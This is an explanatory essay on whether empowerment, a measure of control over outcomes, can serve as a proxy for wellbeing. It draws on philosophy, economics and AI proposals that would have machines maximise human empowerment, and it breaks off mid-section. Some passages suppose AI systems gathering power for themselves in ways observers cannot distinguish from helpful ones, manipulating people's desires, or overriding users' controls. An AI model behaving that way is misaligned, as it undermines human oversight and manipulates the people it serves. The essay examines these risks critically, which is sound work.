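# Why Having More Options Is Not the Same as Wellbeing: The Limits of Empowerment as an Ethical Measure

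## What empowerment measures, what wellbeing is, and why the two seem to go together

In robotics and information theory, empowerment measures how much a person's possible actions can influence what happens next. Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The two often rise together, but an extra option sometimes leaves people worse off. The economist Richard Thaler saw an example as a graduate student, when he put out a bowl of cashew nuts for guests who were waiting for dinner. They quickly ate half of it. Thaler moved the bowl to the pantry, and everyone thanked him. The guests were also economists, and they soon noticed that their theory could not explain their gratitude, because anyone who wanted no more nuts could have stopped eating.

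Thaler told the story in his Nobel lecture, which his business school, Chicago Booth, later published. According to the University of Chicago's *Prof. Richard Thaler delivers Nobel Prize lecture* (2017), he calls things like the position of the bowl "supposedly irrelevant factors", meaning factors that economic theory predicts will make no difference but that do. His explanation is that the guests doubted their own willpower.

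The question is how far a measure of control can stand in for wellbeing. This matters in practice because some researchers propose building machines that maximise people's empowerment without needing information about what anyone values.

### Empowerment in bits

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, looked for a quantity that any organism or robot could usefully pursue when it had no particular task. Designers of adaptive systems normally write a new goal for each system and each job, but many of those goals seemed to have something in common. Othello players do better, other things equal, when they have more legal moves, and people with money can do more things than people without it. The researchers' general advice, based on such cases, was to keep one's options open.

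Counting actions would be a poor way to make that advice precise, because several actions may have the same result and a single action may have several. An agent with a hundred actions and only one outcome controls nothing. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed in 1948 to study the transmission of messages. They treated the person's action as the message, the later state of the world as the signal that arrives, and everything in between as the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

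E = max I(A; S), over all ways of acting p(a)

A is an action, or a sequence of n actions, and S is the state that follows. A way of acting, p(a), assigns a probability to each available action. The mutual information between A and S, written I(A; S), is how much someone who sees the later state learns from it, on average, about which action the person took. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

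Mutual information is also a difference between two uncertainties, H(S) − H(S|A). H(S) is the uncertainty about what will happen before the action is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. If a person's actions lead to many different results, H(S) is large. If those results are mostly luck, H(S|A) is large too, so the difference is small and the person has little control. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take across all ways of choosing actions, so it describes what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do.

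In the original definition, S is what the agent's own sensors register, so influence that the agent can never notice does not count. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives the example of a neuron that a person can cause to fire without perceiving any result. This ability adds nothing to the person's empowerment, though a neurosurgeon might call it control. The restriction makes no difference for an agent that sees the whole state of its world, because it can notice all of its influence.

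A person stands in a hall with eight doors, each of which leads with certainty to a different room. Anyone who knows which door the person chose knows the room, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximize. H(S) is greatest when every room is equally likely, and for k equally likely rooms it is log₂ k. Eight doors therefore give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and sixteen give 4. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, prove more generally that when every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach.

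A person's habits don't affect their empowerment. Someone who takes the first door half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other seven has a mutual information of about 2.4 bits. Someone who always takes the same door has a mutual information of zero, but both people have an empowerment of 3 bits. If all eight doors open into the same room, empowerment falls to zero. Unreliable actions give values in between. For example, if each of two buttons produces its own result nine times in ten and the other button's result the tenth time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

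The first demonstrations used a simulated agent on an endless grid, which could stay put or move one cell at a time. In n steps it could reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so it could reach 5 cells (2.3 bits) in one step and 61 (5.9 bits) in five. Klyubin and his co-authors then added a box. A fixed box slightly lowered the agent's empowerment nearby because it blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push raised its five-step empowerment to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent controlled the box's final position as well as its own.

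These calculations don't depend on whether an outcome is good. If one of the eight rooms is on fire, the person's empowerment in the hall is still 3 bits, as long as they can tell that room from the others. Using a longer horizon partly corrects this. Klyubin and colleagues point out that once an agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Over a long enough horizon, empowerment is therefore lower in a fatal room. It is also lower in prison or after a crippling injury, because both take options away. But pain that leaves a person's abilities intact does not lower empowerment at any horizon.

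This neutrality was deliberate, since it allows one formula to cover a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a person. Klyubin and colleagues accepted the odd results. They observe that if an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash that its own eyes could see, selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

They also meant empowerment as a proxy, something to pursue in place of what matters because it is easier to measure. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle in sight, and without imagining their whole lives with and without one. On this account, having options indicates preparedness, which roughly indicates how likely an organism is to survive and reproduce. In the same introduction, they also warn that an agent that maximises empowerment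 will not pursue a desired goal if reaching it leaves the agent with little empowerment. These points concern biological fitness and useful robot behaviour. Whether empowerment is also a good proxy for wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. This excludes things that are good only as a means, such as money, and things that are good but not good for anyone in particular, such as the serenity of a painting. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided accounts of wellbeing into three kinds, and most later writers have kept his division. The accounts have different implications for an option that a person never uses, such as a night train out of town that they could board any evening.

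Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so the train can matter to a person's wellbeing only through what the person feels. It has some value for a resident who enjoys thinking that it is there, is bad for one who lies awake wondering whether to take it, and has no value for one who has never heard of it. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give people whatever experiences they found most enjoyable, for life, without their knowing that the experiences were unreal. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a serious mistake. A hedonist who disagrees must also accept a very wide gap between wellbeing and empowerment, because a contented user of the machine may have no influence on anything outside it.

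Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Much of this view's standing comes from economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices, and came to treat preference satisfaction as welfare. On the desire theory, the train adds to the resident's wellbeing if the resident wants to be able to leave. It does so even on evenings when the resident doesn't think about leaving, because a desire can be fulfilled without any feeling of fulfilment. The train adds nothing to the wellbeing of someone who wants neither to leave nor to be able to leave.

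Parfit's example of an addictive drug is a problem for the simplest versions of the desire theory. He imagines injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes the person wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and the drug never runs out. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires, the addict gains every day. Parfit finds that implausible and prefers to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. Most people would prefer, globally, not to be addicted. The example also bears on empowerment, because the addict can always get the dose he wants and is no better off for it.

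Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates for the good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his candidates for the bad things include being deceived and being deprived of liberty. If liberty belongs on the list, being able to take the night train can matter in itself. A resident whom the police would stop at the platform has lost something, even if she would never have gone and never learns of the order. Other philosophers would list autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Critics call such theories élitist because they make things good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply is a hybrid theory on which the listed goods benefit only people who want or enjoy them, so having the train available again benefits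 only people who care about it. An objective list that includes liberty is the account most favourable to empowerment, but liberty is one entry among several, and a person can have plenty of it while lacking friends or knowledge.

### Why a larger menu should never hurt

None of these theories equates wellbeing with the number of outcomes within reach. Still, there are good reasons to expect options to help. People's preferences change more than they predict, so an option they have no use for now may suit them later. Options also let people find out what is available before they settle, which is why hardly anyone should buy the first house they view. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, collects arguments of this kind and compares options with money, which people value before they know what they will spend it on. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that agency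 requires the power to reject alternatives, and therefore requires having some.

Some psychological evidence also suggests that empowerment and wellbeing go together. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, cite research on learned helplessness that links poor mental health to situations where people's actions seem to have no effect, or only random ones. They also cite experiments with a control task, in which people found low empowerment frustrating and performed better when their empowerment was high. A laboratory task is very different from a whole life, but this finding is about empowerment as formally defined, not freedom in a looser sense.

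Economists have a stronger argument, which concludes that more options can never hurt. Call the set of options open to a person at one time a menu. Let u(x) be how good option x would be for the person, and let V(A) be the worth of menu A. Someone who will pick the best item gets the value of the best item, so

V(A) = max u(x), over all x in A

Suppose a café offers soup, worth 5 to a customer, and fish, worth 7. The menu is worth 7, the value of its best dish. Adding tripe, worth 2, leaves the menu's value at 7, while adding duck, worth 9, raises it to 9. No addition can lower the value below 7, because the customer can still order the fish. In general, if menu B contains everything in menu A, then B is worth at least as much as A.

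*Dworkin on Choice*, a set of notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College, gives the argument that nobody has to take an additional option, so a person who does not want it loses nothing and a person who does want it gains. The notes use this argument to introduce Gerald Dworkin, a philosopher who rejects it. Standard microeconomics is committed to its conclusion, according to a later set of the Pomona notes. In *Harmful Options*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the same intuition about rational agents, who can respond to a worse offer by continuing what they were doing.

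Empowerment (E), like V, is a maximum over the available ways of acting. Adding an action can raise V or E but cannot lower either, as long as the old actions remain available and keep their effects. This is probably the best formal reason to expect control and welfare to move together, though it is weaker than it looks.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist James Foster (2010) distinguishes ranking menus by their best item, which economists call indirect utility, from ranking them by the number of items. When the outcome of each choice is certain, empowerment ranks menus by number. The tripe raises the customer's empowerment but doesn't make the meal any better. The two rankings can even be opposite when neither menu contains the other. A menu with a single dish worth 9 gives 0 bits of empowerment, while a menu with eight different dishes, each worth 2 or less, gives 3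 bits. The argument for larger menus does not apply to this comparison, because the larger menu doesn't include the dish on the smaller one.

Even when one menu contains the other, the argument rests on five assumptions. One is that the person always finds the best item, without spending time or effort, and then takes it. Thaler's guests did not meet this condition. They agreed that it was best to stop eating but did not trust themselves to stop while the bowl was within reach.

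For empowerment and wellbeing to go together, other people must not react to the options a person has. Dworkin gives the example of prenatal testing. Where abortion is legal, testing makes having a child with Down's syndrome more a matter of choice. Relatives and strangers can then hold parents responsible for something that used to be chance, and parents who would never have used the option may still feel the pressure.

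The formula also works only if the menu doesn't change what the chooser wants or feels. In the formula, the fish is worth 7 whatever else the café serves, so it doesn't apply to a customer who enjoys the fish less after turning down the duck.

The argument also assumes that people want what is good for them. It is about welfare only if u measures welfare, and economists usually infer u from what people choose. Parfit's addict would choose the injection every morning, so a u inferred from those choices would rank the injection above going without it, even if the injection did the addict no good.

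The last assumption is that keeping an option open has no downsides. Someone who moves abroad and keeps their old flat in case things go wrong pays two rents and may put off making friends in the new city.

Each of the four disputed cases breaks one or more of these assumptions. Long lists of options take effort to compare and may lead to worse choices or more regret. Harmful options hurt people who choose badly under temptation, and some cause harm through the reactions of others. People who have lived with few options may stop wanting what they cannot have, so their choices no longer show what would be good for them. Some goods, such as a marriage or a binding promise, depend on giving up alternatives, so anyone who keeps every option open cannot have them.

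## The view that empowering people is nearly enough

Some people who work on AI accept that people can gain control without becoming better off, but still think a machine could safely aim to give people more control. The boldest version of this view is Jacob Cannell's (2022) *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. Cannell argues that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us" and would not need a detailed model of human values.

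### Why almost any goal calls for power

A person who wants to cure a disease, one who wants to found a monastery and one who wants to sail round the world will all get further if they are healthy, well informed and not short of money. Very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro described it for AI in 2008, and Cannell finds the same principle in the 2005 work of Klyubin and his co-authors.

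The further ahead people plan, the more their plans should agree. Someone with a week to live will spend it according to taste. Someone planning for a thousand years has reason to start by securing their health and resources, whatever their tastes are. In the discussion under his essay, Cannell turns this idea into a formula. Let V(wₜ) be how much a person values the state of the world at time t, and let P(wₜ) be the person's power in that state. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later moment counts. With a yearly β of 0.9, a benefit ten years away counts for 35% of the same benefit today, and with 0.99 it counts for 90%. The claim is that, as β approaches 1,

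best plan for Σ βᵗP(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗV(wₜ)

for a wide class of values V. A machine working for a patient enough person could then follow the left-hand side, which does not contain V at all. Whether real people are patient enough is less certain. Cannell writes only that the necessary range of discount rates "seems to include or overlap the human range".

The claim would be very convenient if true, because human values are hard to learn. They also change over time, so errors in a machine's model of them grow. Cannell argues that a machine that properly accounted for this would be very uncertain about what people will value in the distant future, and that the best response to that uncertainty is to give them power.

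In a simple case, a person wants to reach one of eight locked rooms, and a helper who has no idea which one can unlock some of the doors. Each unlocked door adds one-eighth to the chance that the person can reach the right room, so the helper should unlock as many as possible, which also maximises the person's empowerment. But if the helper is 60% sure of one room and thinks the others equally likely, unlocking that door alone is better than unlocking any three of the others, which together have only a 17% chance of including the right one. The case also assumes that every room is harmless and that the person will walk straight to the right one.

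The rest of Cannell's argument concerns how to build the machine. He expects any capable AI to contain a model of the world that includes itself and people, and to be able to estimate empowerment, since its own empowerment would be useful for nearly any task. A selfish machine would find itself in the futures it predicts and choose the one in which it has the most power. An altruistic machine would run the same calculation for someone else. Most technical objections to the altruistic machine therefore apply to the selfish one too, so anyone who thinks human-empowering AI could not work should also doubt that power-seeking AI could. Cannell admits that both machines would begin by gathering power for themselves, so people could hardly tell them apart by what they said or did.

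Cannell also thinks that empowerment covers more of human life than critics suppose. Evolution selects for reproduction, but people reproduce decades after they are born, and for most of that time the best preparation is general. He thinks the drives for knowledge, status and even fun grew out of this need, and that video games are fun because they exaggerate the feeling of gaining control. His main exceptions are sex and the love and altruism that bind people to family and allies.

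Cannell would narrow the original measure to count only the states that a person is likely to be able to reach. Channel capacity counts anything a person's actions could bring about, including things they could do only by luck. For example, anyone could type certain strings of characters today that would give them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out what the strings are.

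### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, had already made a more modest proposal, for robots that share rooms with people. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined three laws for robots. Robots may not injure people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders that don't conflict with this, and they must protect themselves when neither duty forbids it. These laws are hard to build into a machine because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. Salge and Polani replaced each law with a quantity that a robot could calculate from a model of how actions change what people and robots sense.

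The robot maximises the person's empowerment instead of following the law against harm. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, but blocking it makes a difference only when the person is close enough to walk past. A robot that followed the measure would therefore step in front of the laser at the right moment, without needing a rule about lasers or knowing where the person was going. It would also avoid standing so close to the person that it got in the way. In a computer game, an artificial companion built on similar principles killed enemies that were about to shoot the player.

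Salge and Polani replace obedience with "transfer empowerment", the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it and to react to them consistently, so people could learn to steer it with gestures. For self-preservation, the robot maximises its own empowerment, which would fall to zero if it broke down.

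One agent's empowerment can conflict with another's. Salge and Polani point out that control over a shared thing is limited, so if a person fully controls where a robot goes, the robot does not. Similarly, when two people share a thermostat, a machine that empowers one of them may disempower the other.

Salge and Polani do not offer their proposal as a complete ethics for robots. They call the time horizon a critical limitation. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead can stop a bullet or a fall. But an environmental law restricts what people may do now to prevent damage much later, so over a short horizon it looks like a pure loss of empowerment. The formula allows longer horizons, but the computation required grows very quickly as the horizon lengthens. This is a problem for the larger claim, because Cannell's argument holds only for long horizons and the working systems have used short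 ones.

### Experiments with machines that empower people

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared a machine that empowers people with one that guesses what they want. In the first experiment, a simulated person on a small grid tried to walk to a goal, but heavy blocks stood in the way. An assistant could see the person and the blocks, but not the goal, and could push the blocks into neighbouring spaces.

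One version of the assistant kept a list of possible goals and updated the probability of each after every move the person made. Another version had no list and maximised the logarithm of the number of different positions the person and the blocks could end up in, which it estimated from 1,000 sampled sequences of moves. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each kind with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

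| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal, with every space a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

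Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress before time ran out. Empowerment avoided this stalemate but took longer, with nearly twice as many steps in the centre as goal inference with a good list. The results match the case of the eight doors, where opening every door is best if the helper is ignorant but wasteful if the helper is well informed. The test world also had no harmful squares, and the person always headed for the goal.

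The second experiment used real people and a video game called Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots, which could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Du and colleagues rewarded both copilots for successful landings. One also received a bonus for empowerment, so its reward was

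R = R_original + c × E_human

where c is the weight on empowerment. True empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so they replaced it with a rough substitute: how widely the lander's final position varied over ten random continuations.

People landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the empowering copilot 6.4 for making parts of the task easier and the other copilot 5.55. They also felt more in control with the empowering copilot (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions.

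The copilot's success in the user study came from combining a reward for what the players wanted with a small reward for control, whose weight c was only 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Landing lowers the measure of control, even when it is the whole point of the game, because a lander on the ground can reach fewer places than one in the air.

When a reader raised the hovering result, Cannell replied that the game was too short to test his claim. He argued that hovering maximises empowerment only over the next few moments. If the lander had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after the mission, landing safely would be the most empowering plan. He had earlier cited a 2021 experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which the time horizon also mattered. Their assistant stepped aside to let another agent reach a reward at the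 end of a tunnel, but with a shorter horizon it blocked the way because the tunnel offered few places to go.

Cannell is probably right about the lander, but someone still has to choose the time horizon. The reader answered that a short horizon makes a machine hover and a very long one makes it stop people from ever spending their money.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write computer code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, and the programmer then spends time repairing it. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They took existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model estimate how probable the rest of the text was. The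 assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation that satisfied

−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η

where η is a threshold. At η = 4, the value in their study with real people, the continuation needed a probability of more than 1 in 16. The method uses no ratings from users and no guesses about their goals.

Its link to empowerment is indirect. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant may as well type them. This kind of influence depends on the programmer's actual habits, which the original definition of empowerment ignores. Ellis and colleagues also estimate only an upper bound on this influence.

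They first tested the method on 554 contest problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The success rate was on average 192% higher than with ordinary training on the same kind of data. Then 18 people tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen preferred the one with the new training. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.6 per suggestion, against 12.9).

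The trained assistant also interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long, so people may have liked it simply because it was less intrusive. In the simulations, however, limiting an untrained model to very short suggestions produced fewer correct programs than the trained assistant did. Each person spent only 15 minutes with each assistant, on a single contest problem, and the models were far weaker than current ones.

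### Whether people with more control live better

Landing a spacecraft or finishing a program is very different from having a good life. A defender of empowerment can look to surveys for evidence about wellbeing. The World Happiness Report (2026) draws on Gallup polls that ask people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The polls also ask whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives.

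John Helliwell and his co-authors compared national averages from 155 countries between 2005 and 2025, holding constant income, health, social support, generosity and corruption. They estimate that a country where everyone was satisfied with their freedom would score about 1.5 points higher on the ladder than one where nobody was. A more realistic gap of ten percentage points in satisfaction corresponds to a difference of 0.15 points. Social support, meaning having someone to count on in trouble, has a coefficient nearly twice as large as freedom's. When the researchers also account for how people felt the day before, the figure for freedom falls from 1.5 to 0.7. They infer that much of freedom's effect on life evaluations comes through positive emotions.

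These correlations cannot show which way the influence runs. Happier people tend to be healthier and more trusting, and as the World Happiness Report acknowledges, this may make them feel freer. Something else, such as a competent government, could also raise both happiness and the sense of freedom. Because the same people answered the questions about freedom and about life, their moods could have affected both answers. To test this, the researchers split each country's respondents at random and used the answers of one half to predict the life evaluations of the other. The coefficients fell by less than 6%, so individual moods probably explain little of the link. The test cannot rule out a cause that affects a whole country, such as a national habit of giving cheerful answers.

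The survey question is also a poor measure of empowerment. It measures how satisfied people are with their freedom, which already partly reflects their wellbeing. People can truthfully say they are satisfied with few options if they want no others, or dissatisfied with thousands.

Giving people money comes closer to a test, because it lets them do more and leaves the choice to them. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), which studies how to improve wellbeing cost-effectively, cites its own 2022 finding that cash transfers to people in extreme poverty have an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. The finding supports the expectation that more control helps, but the effect is small for people who had so few options to begin with. Money also buys food and medicine, which benefit people when used, so the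 figure cannot isolate the value of having options.

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known experiment on control in an American nursing home in the 1970s. On one floor, residents heard a talk about their responsibility for their own lives, chose a plant to look after, and picked which night to see a film. On another floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, nurses watered the plants, and the staff chose the film night. The residents with more control became more active and said they were happier, and in a follow-up 18 months later, fewer of them had died.

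The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It involved fewer than a hundred people, and because whole floors received the same treatment, any other difference between the floors could explain the result. Langer and Rodin later corrected a statistical error that had made the difference in deaths look much more certain than it was. The treatment also combined choice with encouragement and a plant to care for. It increased empowerment very little, since a choice between two film nights adds only one bit. If the treatment worked, it probably did so by making residents feel in control, which channel capacity does not measure.

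### Fun, suffering and the long term

Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people want control for itself or for what they can do with it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raised this in the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He accepts that evolution may have given people a taste for fun, curiosity and status because these tended to make their ancestors more powerful. But that only explains where the taste came from. Children play long before they have any reason to think that playing will help them later. Byrnes holds that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves. A machine that aimed only to empower them would therefore pursue a different goal from their own.

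Such a machine would prefer people to accumulate resources and never spend them, and would also have a reason to change what people want. Byrnes compares two things an AI might do. It might gather resources and give them to a person to use for the rest of their life, or it might brainwash the person into craving power so that they gather more resources themselves. He does not see how the empowerment formula would distinguish the good case from the bad one. Cannell replies that an AI much more capable than people could create wealth for them more effectively than it could turn them into better earners. This may well be true, but it means people's characters are safe only as long as changing them is less efficient than creating wealth for them.

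Cannell concedes more about spending. He says that empowerment is a good guide only to the "long term component" of what people value, which is why his title includes the word "almost". He thinks that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another, as when money spent on an evening with friends strengthens the friendships. An expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception. For such short-term goods, he would have the machine learn what people like, which he expects to be much easier than learning what they will value in the distant future.

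Cannell has also suggested a fixed handover date. An AI built to maximise people's empowerment in 2048 would have no reason to care how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the hoarding problem, provided the AI kept that goal.

The concession about short-term goods is larger than "almost" suggests. Pleasure and pain happen at particular moments, so for a hedonist these goods are all of wellbeing. Even over a long horizon, the goal of empowering people gives a machine no reason to prevent pain that leaves their abilities intact. The machine would therefore need a model of what people enjoy and suffer from, although the approach was meant to avoid the need for a detailed model of their values. Cannell can fairly reply that this part is easier to learn, since it is easier to tell that a burn hurts than to predict what a ten-year-old will want at fifty. Byrnes suspects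 that a good enough model would make empowerment unnecessary as a separate aim, because a machine whose goal was human flourishing would give people power whenever it helped.

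## Two opposing views: freedom as a separate good, and options as a means

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about what a machine should aim for, but both value power mainly for what it leads to. Philosophers and economists have long argued about that assumption. Bhattacharya (2020), in *When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?*, illustrates the dispute by comparing two worlds. In one, every family chooses its children's schools. In the other, an all-knowing planner, without asking, sends each child to the school the family would have chosen, so every child attends the same school in both worlds.

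People who value freedom for itself think the planner's families are missing something, while people who value options only for their results see no loss and may prefer the planner, who saves everyone from attending open days. Neither group measures wellbeing by the number of options, because the first regards freedom as a good separate from wellbeing and the second doesn't count an option as a good until it produces a result.

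### Fasting, starving and hunger strikes

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that how well people are doing is shown by what they can do and be, not by their income or satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a capability is something a person can achieve if they choose to, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling, and a functioning is a capability they have realised. Owning the right goods guarantees neither, since a wheelchair user with a free bus pass still can't travel by bus if the buses have no ramps. Empowerment fits Sen's view on this point because it depends on what a person's actions can bring about, not on what they own.

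Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally malnourished. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* uses this example to explain why Sen considers both functionings and capabilities. Both people have the same functioning, but only the fasting person could eat. If eating and not eating are the only outcomes considered, the fasting person has 1 bit of empowerment and the starving person has none.

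Sen also suggests describing fasting more precisely, as going without food when one could eat. The person who fasts and the person who starves have then achieved different things, and the freedom to eat is already part of what the first has achieved. This makes it less obvious that freedom and wellbeing are separate goods, because a theory of wellbeing could include choosing one's own meals among the things that make a life go well.

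Sen's Dewey Lectures, published in 1985, also distinguish wellbeing, which is how well a person's own life goes, from agency, which concerns whatever the person has reason to pursue and may include other people's lives or a country's independence. A person can achieve either or merely be free to achieve it, so Sen has four things to assess. A hunger striker who has food available is free to be well nourished but isn't. If the strike has a real chance of overturning an unjust law, the striker also has a good deal of agency freedom, and if the law is overturned, the striker has succeeded as an agent while sacrificing wellbeing. A helper who cared only about the striker's wellbeing would try to get them to eat, while one who cared about their agency might hand out leaflets against the law.

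Gaining freedom as an agent can even lower a person's wellbeing. Sen imagines someone eating a sandwich by a river while a stranger drowns too far away to reach. If the stranger were close to the bank instead, the person could save a life, which most people would want to be able to do. The person would also have more empowerment, because the stranger's fate would depend on their actions. But the rescue would leave the person worse off, because they would have to abandon the sandwich and get into cold water.

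### Options whose use nobody can predict

Schmidt's comparison of options with money comes from Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia. In a passage Schmidt quotes, Carter observes that people want money for chocolate or Mozart recordings, but also to satisfy "whatever our future desires turn out to be". Carter calls this second kind of value non-specific. A liberty has non-specific value if it is worth having whatever it is a liberty to do. It has specific value as the liberty to do some particular thing, such as practising a religion or crossing the street, to use the philosopher Michael Garnett's examples.

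The argument for non-specific value starts from the fact that people can't tell in advance which liberties they will need. This gives them a reason to want liberties whose content they can't foresee, which they wouldn't have if a liberty were valuable only for its content. So the amount of freedom itself matters, and it makes sense to ask who has more.

Cannell could accept all of this, since a helper who doesn't know which option a person needs should make as many available as possible. Carter goes further. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he says that liberals generally treat freedom as "an independent standard of evaluation", which they do not define in terms of wellbeing or utility. He recalls an East German dictionary that defined freedom as the recognition of necessity. On that definition, a government could make its citizens freer by persuading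 them that the border fence was necessary. Carter instead measures freedom by how much action is open to a person, regardless of the person's attitudes.

The argument from ignorance doesn't establish that freedom is a separate good because, as Schmidt notes, something can have non-specific value purely as a means. The school planner is never ignorant, so families in that world don't need spare options as insurance. Anyone who thinks those families have still lost something needs a different argument.

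Schmidt cites Thomas Hurka for the view that agency requires the power to reject alternatives. As Bhattacharya explains it, Hurka values agency as having an effect on the world, and preventing something counts as an effect. A family that picks one of four schools brings about one outcome and prevents three, while a family assigned to a school by a planner does neither. Each extra option is one more thing to reject, so agency in this sense grows with the number of options, much as empowerment does. But a shopper who passes over 40 washing powders prevents far more outcomes than someone who chooses between two careers, even though most philosophers who value choice think the choice of career matters more.

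In *Choice*, Dowding (1992) defends the narrower view that choosing is valuable in itself only because it helps people discover what they prefer. The planner's families, for example, never find out what they want from a school. But this benefit shrinks once people know what they prefer, and Dowding concludes that increasing choice has little value in itself.

Some of Schmidt's arguments concern whole societies. People learn from their neighbours' experiments as well as their own, and they normally have to leave one another some choices to treat each other as free and equal. The second argument is perhaps the most convincing account of what the planner takes away, because even a planner who never makes a mistake treats parents as people who don't need to be asked.

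### Why three modest axioms lead to counting

Anyone who treats freedom as a separate good needs a way to tell when a person has more of it. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three conditions that seemed reasonable for ranking menus of options by the freedom they offer, and worked out which rankings satisfied them. In the symbols below, A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same.

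| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference between no-choice situations | All menus with a single item offer the same freedom | {x} ~ {y} |
| Strict monotonicity | Two different items offer more freedom than one of them alone | {x, y} ≻ {x} |
| Independence | Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare | A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, for z in neither menu |

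Each axiom is easy to accept. A person with only one option has no choice, however good that option is, and adding a second option gives them a choice. If one menu offers more freedom than another, adding the same option to both hardly seems a reason to reverse their ranking.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies all three axioms and is also reflexive and transitive. (Reflexive means that every menu offers at least as much freedom as itself. Transitive means that if A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.) With |A| for the number of items in A, the ranking is

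A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

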